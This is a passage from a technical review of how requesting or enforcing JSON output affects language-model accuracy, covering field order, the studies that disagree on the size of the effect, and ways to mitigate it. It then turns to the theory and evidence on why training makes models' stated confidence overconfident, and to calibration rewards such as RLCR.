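As the first section explained, reasoning can only influence an answer that comes after it. With an enforced schema, the order of the fields depends on how the provider builds the grammar. OpenAI keeps the order the developer listed them in. Gemini's API used to sort them alphabetically by default, according to Google documentation quoted in a forum thread, *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?* In the running example, that would put "reasoning" last, after "answer" and "confidence". Google announced in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) that the API now keeps the schema's order, starting with the Gemini 2.5 models.

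Neither JSON mode nor a prompt that asks for JSON guarantees the order of the keys. The prompt can request an order, but the developer has to check some raw replies to see whether the model follows it.

### The first test: losses in reasoning, gains in classification

The order of fields became central to a dispute over the first systematic test of how much JSON output lowers accuracy. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with JSON and two other structured formats on five models, using nine versions of each prompt. Three tasks required reasoning: the math problems of GSM8K, joining the last letters of a list of names (Last Letter), and tracking objects through a series of swaps (Shuffled Objects). Four were classification tasks, such as DDXPlus, in which the model chooses a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases. The table gives average accuracy, in percent,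 for three of the models on three of the tasks.

| Model | Task | Free text | JSON by instruction | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Last Letter | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| | GSM8K | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| | DDXPlus | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Last Letter | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| | GSM8K | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| | DDXPlus | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Last Letter | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
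| | GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| | DDXPlus | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning, and that stricter ones generally do more harm. Their results include exceptions, such as Llama solving more math problems in JSON mode than when the prompt only asked for JSON. They suggested that classification improves because the format narrows the choice of answers.

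The order of the JSON keys explains much of the drop in the last column more simply than JSON itself does. Tam and colleagues inspected GPT-3.5's JSON-mode replies on Last Letter and found that every one put "answer" before "reason", while the free-text replies gave the reasoning first. The experiment therefore compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning, which makes a large difference on such tasks in any format.

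Some of the losses in the middle column probably come from broken JSON. Claude 3 Haiku, which is not in the table, fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on GSM8K, but 60% of its JSON replies had parsing errors. Llama lost 26 points on the same task, with an error rate of 23%. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors are not the main cause overall. They are clearly right about GPT-3.5, which lost 27 points on GSM8K even though its JSON almost always parsed. But it scored 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON without prescribing the fields, so JSON syntax accounted for very little of the loss, and the rest came from something in the prescribed schemas. Its score with a schema also varied a lot between versions of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 12 points.

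A later test in the same paper used GPT-4o-mini with an enforced schema, and the large losses disappeared. Accuracy with the schema was 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% for free text, and 81.8% on Shuffled Objects, compared with 82.9%. On Last Letter, accuracy was higher with the schema, at 86.1% compared with 83.1%. Each of these gaps is smaller than the standard deviation of the free-text score across prompts.

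### Kurt's reply

In *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt rejected the paper's conclusion. Kurt works for .txt, a company that sells structured generation, so he had a commercial interest in the outcome, but he based his criticisms on the paper's published data, so anyone can check them.

The most serious criticism concerns the prompts. In the Llama run that scored below 10% on Last Letter, the only format instruction was "You must use the tool". The prompt did not mention JSON, describe the fields or explain what the tool was, whereas the free-text prompt specified the form of the reply. The criticism is valid, because masking distorts output most when the model hasn't been told the required format. The result is therefore almost no evidence about JSON with a proper prompt. The criticism does not apply to the middle column of the table, because those prompts did describe the fields.

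Kurt also objected to the use of a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the answers from free text. He rescored the recorded replies to one Last Letter prompt in three ways:

| Method of extracting the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strict pattern: the exact phrase that the prompt requested | 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 |
| Flexible patterns, which also accept forms such as "e-S-S-E" | 0.61 |

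The method that Tam and colleagues called a "perfect text parser" was not perfect. They had compared GPT-4 Turbo with human readers, who agreed with it on 293 of 300 replies. They then used the cheaper Claude 3 Haiku because it agreed best with GPT-4 Turbo. But correcting the parser's error raises the free-text score from 0.57 to 0.61, which makes the result worse for JSON.

A more damaging problem is that free-text replies were scored more leniently than JSON replies. Claude extracted answers from free-text replies even when they broke the requested format, while a JSON reply could lose its score over a syntax error. In the paper's own data on GSM8K, a strict pattern found the right answer in only 43.7% of GPT-3.5's free-text replies, against 75.5% for Claude. The strict figure is lower than the 49.3% that GPT-3.5 scored with JSON. Researchers should parse both formats leniently when studying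 reasoning, and strictly when studying whether software can use the replies.

Kurt also complains that the paper confuses JSON mode with structured generation, and he is partly right. For OpenAI's models, what the paper calls JSON mode was function calling, and GPT-3.5's replies had no enforced schema. The open-weight models, however, ran on software that offers constrained decoding.

He then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama-3-8B. Enforcement raised accuracy from 0.77 to 0.78 on GSM8K, from 0.73 to 0.77 on Last Letter and from 0.41 to 0.44 on Shuffled Objects. The 0.73 is easy to misread. His summary labels it "unstructured", but it comes from a prompt that asked for JSON without enforcing it. The full results for Last Letter are:

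| Prompt | Not enforced | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Free text with a fixed closing phrase | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| JSON | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Each row compares the same prompt with and without enforcement, a comparison the original paper lacked. The gains are small, and since Last Letter has only 150 questions, a gain of 0.04 is six questions and could easily be chance. Kurt's enforced formats also allowed only answers of exactly four letters, which ruled out some wrong answers in advance. The rows can't be compared with each other, because the JSON prompt had different instructions, including an expert role, and a differently written example.

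Kurt's conclusion that structured generation clearly does not hurt performance goes well beyond this evidence. He used one small model, and both of his Last Letter prompts contained a worked example. He had also changed the example in the original free-text prompt from two names to four, to match the questions. His results show that enforcement need not hurt performance when the prompt demonstrates the format, which a zero-shot prompt does not do.

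### Castillo's tests on Gemini

Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, repeated the reasoning tasks on Gemini 1.5 Flash, with and without solved examples. At first, enforcing the schema cost more than ten points on every task. Castillo then noticed that the answers came before the reasoning. He tried 100 randomly generated schemas, and the API returned the fields in alphabetical order every time. Renaming "answer" to "solution", which comes after "reasoning" in the alphabet, removed the general drop. He found no such fix for function calling, where the order was less predictable, and left it out. The zero-shot results after the renaming, in percent, were:

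| Task | Free text | Schema in the prompt | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.7 | 93.8 | 93.0 |
| Last Letter | 82.7 | 80.0 | 81.3 |
| Shuffled Objects | 97.2 | 92.3 | 86.2 |

Tam and colleagues reported 47.8% and 0.7% for Gemini's JSON mode on the first two tasks. Castillo also improved the prompts in other ways, but his finding leaves little doubt that field order caused most of the drop.

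The 11-point loss on Shuffled Objects, however, remained after the fix. With three solved examples, the enforced schema still scored 8 points below free text, while the schema in the prompt scored 6 points above it. Kurt's explanation, that the prompt never mentions the format, does not fit well either, because Castillo told the model which fields to fill in. Masking may be responsible, but the enforced version also moved the schema from the prompt to the API settings, so two things changed at once. Lee and colleagues later varied the prompt and the enforcement separately.

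## Controlled experiments on what JSON costs in accuracy

Castillo's tests on Gemini left open whether accuracy fell because the prompt asked for JSON or because the API enforced it. Researchers can separate the two by asking a model the same questions with free-form output, with a prompt that asks for JSON, and with that same prompt plus constrained decoding. The loss then splits into two parts:

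format cost = request cost + enforcement cost

request cost = accuracy with free-form output − accuracy with JSON requested

enforcement cost = accuracy with JSON requested − accuracy with JSON enforced

A negative cost is a gain.

### Small effects on GPT-4o

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, measured how asking for structured output affects GPT-4o's accuracy on eight datasets, including GSM8K, Last Letter and Shuffled Objects. They compared plain text with three structured formats, JSON, XML and YAML. Every prompt asked for reasoning before the answer and included no solved examples. They ran each comparison with five personas: a chef, a detective, a judge, an artist and a role suited to the task, such as a math teacher.

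The paper then tests which of these changes affected whether the answers were correct. The format, the persona, both or neither might matter. When both matter, a further test looks for a statistical link between format and persona among answers of the same correctness. This splits that case in two, giving the paper's five "causal structures". The test for an effect of format uses only the questions that GPT-4o got right in one format and wrong in the other. If JSON changes about as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong, its effect is not significant.

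Format had no significant effect in 43 of 48 scenarios, but that count overstates the size of the study. The 48 scenarios are 24 pairs of a dataset and a format, each counted at two significance levels. Format had a significant effect in two pairs at p < 0.05 and in three at p < 0.1. Chance alone would produce an average of 1.2 and 2.4 such pairs, respectively.

GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K was 95.1% with JSON and 95.4% without it. JSON made a significant difference only on Shuffled Objects, where accuracy fell from 99.2% to 96.5%. Larger effects could go undetected on small datasets, though. On a set of 40 questions about mobile networks, JSON scored eight points higher than plain text, and even that difference was not significant.

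The result does not hold for every OpenAI model. JSON lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on Shuffled Objects from 98.5% to 85.9%, while the reasoning model o3 got every question right in all three structured formats.

### Larger losses in open-weight models

Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models and four commercial ones on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. They asked for replies in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and described each format with a grammar, two solved examples or both. A correct answer counted even if the reply broke the format. On MATH-500, their first scoring script missed many correct answers in formatted replies, so they replaced it with a language model as judge. This reduced the average accuracy loss from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the loss they first measured came from the grading.

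The open-weight models, which have 3 to 32 billion parameters, were tested in 144 comparisons with free-form output, half of them with the format enforced. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 comparisons and rose significantly in 4. If format had no effect, chance would produce about seven significant results, split between losses and gains. In the JSON comparisons, average accuracy was 61.5% with free-form output. It fell 5.1 points to 56.4% when the prompt asked for JSON, and another 2.1 points to 54.3% when JSON was enforced.

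The other formats showed a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues found a significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, benchmark and format, and in 36 of those 39 the effect appeared even when the prompt only requested the format.

Reply length may be part of the explanation. The structured reply was shorter than the free-form one in 71% of cases, and the median change was a reduction of 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong least often when the two replies were about equally long, and more than 40% of the time when the format shortened or lengthened the reply most. This fits the finding of Ariel and colleagues that accuracy on GSM8K rose with the share of long replies.

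Three of the four commercial models lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format without enforcing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast gained 2.5 each, mostly on the logic puzzles. GPT-5-nano, an older model, lost 5.2. Enforcing JSON did not lower the three newer models' average accuracy either. But enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on MATH-500 by 59 points, because the model often filled the answer field with a placeholder about solving the problem instead of a solution.

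### Whether the request or the enforcement is responsible

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book on running and evaluating open-weight models, reaches the opposite conclusion about the source of the loss. Verma gave three models 200 GSM8K questions under five random seeds, with their reasoning mode off. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
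| Free-form | 83.9 | 90.9 | 73.8 |
| JSON requested | 80.5 | 95.1 | 79.5 |
| JSON enforced | 55.2 | 93.9 | 75.1 |
| Request cost | 3.4 | −4.2 | −5.7 |
| Enforcement cost | 25.3 | 1.2 | 4.4 |

Verma concludes that enforcing JSON in the decoder lowers accuracy and that asking for it in the prompt has almost no effect, but only Llama shows a large drop from enforcement. The figures for gpt-oss-20b are doubtful, because Yuan and colleagues measured 96.2% for the same model on GSM8K with free-form output, 22 points higher than Verma's result. Something in Verma's setup probably lowered the score. Verma had already found one such fault. Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% because its reasoning mode was on and its replies reached the token limit before the answer.

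The result for Llama is harder to dismiss, but Yuan and colleagues also tested that model, and in their experiment just asking for JSON in the prompt, without enforcing it, lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 84.1% with plain text to 60.3%. Accuracy in both studies fell from about 84% to between 55% and 60%, but the loss appeared at a different step in each.

A difference in how often the model obeyed the request could explain this. Suppose that writing in JSON costs d points and that a share s of the replies to a plain request are really in JSON. Then

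request cost = s · d

enforcement cost = (1 − s) · d

Verma's figures for Llama would fit d = 28.7 and s = 0.12, meaning that Llama seldom replied in JSON until the decoder forced it to. This is a guess, since Verma's chapter does not give the share of valid replies. Llama also wrote valid JSON for every function call in another of Verma's tests, which counts against this explanation. The chapter does not give the schema either, and a schema with no reasoning field, or with the answer first, could cause a loss of this size by itself. The 60.3% from Yuan and colleagues covers only questions with valid JSON replies under every persona, so s is 1 and the request accounts for the whole loss.

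Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that enforcement cannot lower accuracy under certain conditions. Take a fixed prompt x and a fixed reasoning trace r, and let a* be the correct answer, which the format must allow. At each step t on the way to a*, let Zₜ be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens. Masking divides by Zₜ at every step, so

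P_enforced(a* | x, r) = P(a* | x, r) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T) ≥ P(a* | x, r)

The inequality holds because no Zₜ is greater than 1. A correct answer therefore does not become less likely, but a wrong answer can gain much more probability, as the confidence of 0 did in the earlier example where the mask allowed only integers.

Two of the proof's conditions limit what it shows. It counts an answer in a broken format as wrong, so some of the benefit of enforcement comes from replies that a lenient grader would have accepted. It also holds the reasoning fixed, whereas a schema with a "reasoning" field applies the mask to the reasoning too.

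Nguyen and colleagues' experiments match the conditions of the proof more closely than most. In one test on Last Letter, six Qwen models reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the answer from the same reasoning with and without enforcement. Enforcement raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. The rules also excluded some impossible answers, as Kurt's did, so the gain does not come from the format alone.

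*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the proof. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into JSON calendar entries. When the prompt asked for JSON, 91.5% of the entries were correct, but only 48.0% were correct when the same object was enforced. All replies were valid in both conditions. In 102 of the 104 incorrect entries under enforcement, only the duration was wrong, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

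Accuracy fell by 43 points, so either the prompts differed or the grammar was stricter than the validity check. If the prompts had been identical and the grammar had allowed everything the model wrote without enforcement, the mask would have had almost nothing to remove. A grammar may fix spacing and the order of fields, for example, while a check on parsed JSON ignores both. The experiment shows that enforcement can go badly wrong in practice, but not that masking invalid tokens is itself harmful.

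The request for JSON is the better-supported explanation for most open-weight models, because Lee and colleagues varied the request and enforcement separately on far more models and tasks than Verma did. Enforcement still matters in mathematics, though. In their MATH-500 results, requesting JSON lowered the six open-weight models' scores by 6.6 points on average, and enforcing it increased the loss to 11.0 points. One possible reason is that JSON needs special codes for line breaks and backslashes, which are both common in written mathematics.

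### Why Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nothing in one study and 36 points in another

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The model scored 88.7% with a short request for step-by-step reasoning and 52.5% with JSON. Lee and colleagues found that the same model scored 91.8% on MATH-500 with free-form output, and about one percentage point higher when the prompt asked for JSON.

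Lee and colleagues asked for JSON with only two fields, the reasoning and the answer. Fan's JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long. Before giving the final answer, the model had to restate and classify the problem, estimate its difficulty, list every known value with its unit and role, name likely pitfalls, fill in seven fields for each step, and describe another way to check the result.

To separate the effect of JSON from the effect of the long instructions, Fan wrote a prose prompt that asked for nearly the same content under plain headings. Haiku scored 80.7% with this prompt. Fan therefore attributes 8 points of the loss to the detailed instructions and 28 to the JSON format.

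However, each reply could have at most 2,048 tokens, and about half of the JSON replies reached that limit. Fan repeated the JSON test with higher limits:

| Prompt | Token limit | Replies that reached the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% |
| JSON with the long schema | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| JSON with the long schema | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| JSON with the long schema | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

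With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the same as Lee and colleagues used, the loss shrinks from 36.2 points to 4.7. JSON then scores higher than the prose prompt did with 2,048 tokens. Since Fan raised the limit only for JSON, the comparison with prose is weak evidence that the format itself lowers Haiku's accuracy. Fan also reports that no reply failed to parse, but when the script could not read the JSON, it took the last number in the text as the answer. In an unfinished reply, that number is usually not the answer, and 45 of the 49 unfinished replies were wrong.

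Schema length matters for the same reason. Haiku scored 90.3% on the same problems when Fan asked it for only "reasoning" and "answer", compared with 86.0% for step-by-step reasoning in that batch. A medium-length schema also gave 86.0%, and the long one gave 55.3%. The short schema is almost the same as the one Lee and colleagues used, and the two studies' results with it agree.

Question difficulty alone explains little of the accuracy loss, because Haiku lost nothing on Fan's problems with the short schema. But harder problems need longer solutions, which are more likely to reach a token limit. On the easier GSM8K problems, Haiku scored 96% both with and without the long schema.

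A long schema can also lower accuracy when every reply is finished. None of GPT-4o-mini's replies to the hard problems reached the token limit, but its accuracy was 62.3% with step-by-step reasoning, 53.7% with detailed prose and 34.3% with the long JSON schema. Its long-schema score was still only 36% after the limit was raised to 8,192 tokens. With the short schema, it scored 58.3%, close to its 59.0% for step-by-step reasoning in the same batch.

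Fan's explanation is that reasoning and formatting compete for a model's limited capacity. The results fit this, but the schemas differ in length, nesting and number of fields all at once, so it is unclear which of these lowers accuracy. In 81 cases, the model answered correctly with free-form reasoning but incorrectly with the long schema. It skipped reasoning steps in 30 of the incorrect answers and made an arithmetic error in 22.

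Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first lost almost no accuracy with the long schema, scoring 88.7%, compared with 89.3% for step-by-step reasoning. When Fan later repeated the long-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its results in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan suspects a change in the provider's systems. A developer who had tested this prompt only once, before the change, would not have known that its accuracy could fall by more than 25 points.

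### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

A developer can avoid much of the accuracy loss by letting the model finish reasoning in ordinary text before it writes any JSON. The model can add the JSON at the end of the same reply, or a second call can convert the answer. Reasoning models do something similar without being prompted to.

Lee and colleagues tested the two-call version on their open-weight models. The first call answered the question with no mention of a format, and the second converted the reply to the required format. Compared with a single formatted reply, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. On MATH-500, a single formatted reply had lowered the models' scores by 5 to 10 points on average, but with two calls every model came within 3 points of its free-form score.

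On GPQA Diamond, four of the six models scored 4 to 8 points higher with two calls than with free-form output. The second call was only meant to reformat the first reply, so some of this gain probably came from replies that gave no clear answer until the second call required one.

Turning on the models' reasoning mode produced a larger average gain, 9.2 points, but also more losses. It led to 43 significant improvements and 11 significant losses, with the losses mostly on the logic puzzles. Using two calls was therefore safer, though it roughly doubled the number of tokens.

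Fan tested the version with a single reply. The prompt told the model to solve the problem in natural language and then to put the solution into JSON. The share of the lost accuracy that this recovers is

recovery = (accuracy with delayed JSON − accuracy with immediate JSON) / (accuracy with free-form output − accuracy with immediate JSON)

| Model | Free-form | Immediate JSON | Delayed JSON | Recovery |
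|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0 | 54.3 | 82.0 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6 | 37.4 | 56.7 | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 42.0 | 58.3 | over 100% |

These recovery rates overstate the benefit of the delay, because the delayed JSON was also much simpler than the long schema. It had three main fields, about as many as Fan's medium schema. Haiku scored 86.0% with the medium schema and no delay, so a shorter schema was enough to remove its accuracy loss. GPT-4o-mini scored only 47.1% with the medium schema, about ten points lower than with delayed JSON, so the delay probably did help this model.

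Separating the steps does not always improve accuracy. On Last Letter, Nguyen and colleagues compared enforced JSON containing a reasoning field against a two-step method, in which the model reasons freely and JSON is enforced only in the second step. The two-step method scored 13 to 21 points higher in four Qwen models, almost the same in a fifth, and 6 points lower in Qwen3-8B.

Forced function calling can instead remove the reasoning. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply with a function call, its accuracy on the hard problems was 10%, compared with 60% for free-form output and 51% for JSON mode. The model wrote only the arguments of the call, with a median length of 328 tokens instead of 752. When it could choose whether to call the function, it did so in only 8 of 100 cases and scored 57%. Haiku, which could write text before its call, scored 88%.

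Function calling need not be this harmful. Yuan and colleagues defined a function with a "reasoning" parameter before "answer", and GPT-4o scored 96.0% on GSM8K with it, compared with 95.4% for plain text. Their questions were easier and their model was stronger, but the comparison suggests that a function should at least have a reasoning field before the answer field.

### Current frontier models

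None of these studies tested the flagship models of late 2026. The most capable model in them is Claude Opus 4.7, which Fan tested on 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its accuracy was 96.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 91.0% with JSON. It solved ten problems only without JSON and three only with it, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.09). On GPQA Diamond, its accuracy was 4.0 points lower with JSON, also not a statistically significant difference.

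Fan combined the two benchmarks after seeing the results and got p = 0.02. But adding 500 mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test on which JSON made no difference, made the result statistically insignificant again. With Opus's reasoning mode on, the gap on AIME was 2.3 points, which could also be due to chance.

The current flagship models of several developers always reason before they reply, so they already separate reasoning from formatting. A short schema like the one in the running example should therefore reduce their accuracy only slightly, and the results for o3 and Opus 4.7 are consistent with that. A direct test would need several hundred graded questions, because a five-point drop is hard to distinguish from chance variation in a set as small as Fan's 133 problems.

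## Theory: what a stated probability should be and why training distorts it

Whether a model learns to fill in the "confidence" field accurately depends on how its developers scored replies during training. Some scoring methods reward a number that matches the real chance of being right, some ignore the number, and some reward exaggeration.

### A score that rewards the true probability

Suppose that an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states a confidence of c. The squared error behind the Brier score is (1 − c)² if the answer is correct and c² if it is wrong, so the expected loss is

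L(c) = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

Multiplying this out gives p − 2pc + c², which is the same as

L(c) = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term doesn't depend on c. The second term is zero when c = p and positive otherwise, so the expected loss is smallest when the model states its true chance of being correct. With p = 0.70, stating 0.70 gives an expected loss of 0.21, and stating 0.95 gives 0.2725.

Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Some reasonable-looking scores lack it. If the loss were the absolute difference between c and the outcome, its expected value would be p + c(1 − 2p), which falls as c rises whenever p is above one half. A model with a 70% chance of being right would then minimize its expected loss by stating 100.

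Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a predictor with limited information or computation can be uncertain about a settled fact. A probability therefore makes sense here, even though "polonium" is either the right answer or it isn't. One can think of p as the share of correct answers among the cases the model cannot tell apart.

### Grading that rewards guessing

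Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p, and an abstention scores 0, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks used this kind of grading (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*). They argue that developers who optimize for such scores end up with models that guess.

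Their remedy is to state a penalty in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. The expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore pays only if the chance of being correct exceeds the threshold. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. With a 70% chance it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2 points, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

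The algebra holds for any test-taker that knows p and maximizes its expected points. Experiments are needed to show whether a chat model acts this way when given such a prompt.

The argument about benchmarks also has limited bearing on stated confidence, because it concerns the choice between answering and abstaining. Accuracy grading ignores the "confidence" field, so a wrong answer scores the same with 50 as with 100. Such grading therefore rewards neither accurate confidence numbers nor higher ones.

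### How post-training could raise confidence

A base model is usually trained to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token, and this loss is a proper scoring rule. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use this to explain why base models often give calibrated answers. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability would reduce the loss, and training should already have made such an easy improvement.

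Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type can reduce its loss. They assume that real training finds all the easy adjustments, for which they have only partial proofs, but their experiments fit this assumption. Across models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, while chat models and base models that used chain of thought were not.

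This calibration concerns how often the model gives each answer when sampled repeatedly, and it need not extend to a confidence that the model writes as a number. Damani and colleagues asked the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence on HotpotQA questions, and the stated values had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.53. At least in this model, stated confidence was already poorly calibrated before post-training.

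The best-supported explanation for high stated confidence is that reward models give it higher scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then train the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models pairs of replies that differed only in the confidence stated at the end, a random number from 7 to 10 in one and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently gave higher scores to the replies with the higher number, even for replies that people had rejected. A chat model trained on such scores is rewarded for writing a high number after every answer.

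Leng and colleagues also tested the explanation by fine-tuning the reward model to favor high confidence on preferred replies and low confidence on rejected ones. Llama-3-8B trained with the new reward model had an ECE on GSM8K 0.064 lower than with ordinary training, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Calibration was worse when they kept the old reward model and only added confidence requests to the training prompts. This is good evidence that the bias contributes to overconfidence, although the chat models they trained had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

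Another explanation is that preference training narrows the range of answers. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, a model that reflected their judgments would favor it 70 to 30, but training tends to make the model favor it much more strongly. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that this "preference collapse" carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct. Further fine-tuning on questions with known answers reduced ECE from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07. This shows that the damage can be reversed, but it doesn't establish that preference collapse caused it.

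Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, derive a similar effect for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chat model on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. Let Δ measure how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply than that of the rejected one. With σ as the logistic function and β as a positive constant, the loss for the pair is −ln σ(βΔ), and its slope is

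−β · σ(−βΔ)

When all the recorded judgments on a pair agree, the slope is negative for every finite Δ, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. If a share s of annotators prefers one reply and the rest prefer the other, the average loss is lowest at the finite gap where σ(βΔ) = s.

Huang and colleagues then compared five base models with their chat versions on 22,267 factual questions. The chat versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with a token probability of at least 0.95. For Mistral-7B, 4% of the base model's answers in that probability range were wrong, compared with 25% of the chat version's. The chat template explains part of the increase, but three chat models given the same bare prompts as their base versions still made 4 to 14 times as many of these errors.

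Unlimited growth of Δ is probably not the main cause. When Huang and colleagues capped it, confident errors fell by 35% after eight passes over the training data, but by at most 11% after one. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) suggests instead that training fails to separate certainty about the format from certainty about the answer. A model that learns to be certain it should reply with a single letter may also become overconfident about which letter is correct.

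All of this evidence on narrowing comes from token probabilities, and any effect of narrowing on stated confidence is conjecture. Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated probabilities were better calibrated than those estimated from repeated samples, which is a reason not to treat stated confidence and token probabilities as the same thing.

A third explanation concerns a form of distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the model that sees a solution or other help, and the student learns to match the teacher's output without seeing that help. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the help raises the teacher's success rate, that rate is on average too high a target for the student's confidence. In one of the paper's experiments, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence on science questions rose from 0.90 to 0.97 after such training. Accuracy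 rose more, from 31% to 49%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy, which was already 59 points before training, shrank to 48.

The importance of each mechanism in the leading commercial models is unknown because their developers do not publish full training recipes. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which show that its multiple-choice probabilities were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. Evidence on open models is mixed. In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) at first found that post-training did not always worsen calibration, but it consistently did under stricter conditions of analysis. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a study of model internals, still lists comparing stated confidence across checkpoints from successive training stages as future work.

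### Training on correctness and confidence together

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of z, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence as well, and subtract the squared error:

R = z − (c − z)²

They call this method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Using the expected Brier loss from above, the expected reward is

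p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)²

For any given answer, this is largest when c = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. The reward therefore creates no conflict between accuracy and calibration.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score would bring that problem back, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. An answer with an honest confidence of 0.5 would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would get 0.

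The reward is also closely related to the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues. If their points are multiplied by 1 − t, a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If a model with confidence c answers whenever t is below c, then averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a correct answer earns c − c²/2 and a wrong one loses c²/2. The RLCR rewards are exactly twice these amounts, 2c − c² and −c², so training with RLCR is like applying the penalty rule at every threshold at once.

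Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many of which lacked some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They tested it on HotpotQA and six datasets it had not trained on.

| Test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
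| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets | None (base model) | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training on correctness alone gives the same results as stating 100% every time: ECE and the Brier score both equal the error rate, and AUROC is 0.50. On HotpotQA, this training still lowered ECE compared with the base model, because accuracy rose closer to the stated confidence. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed and ECE got worse.

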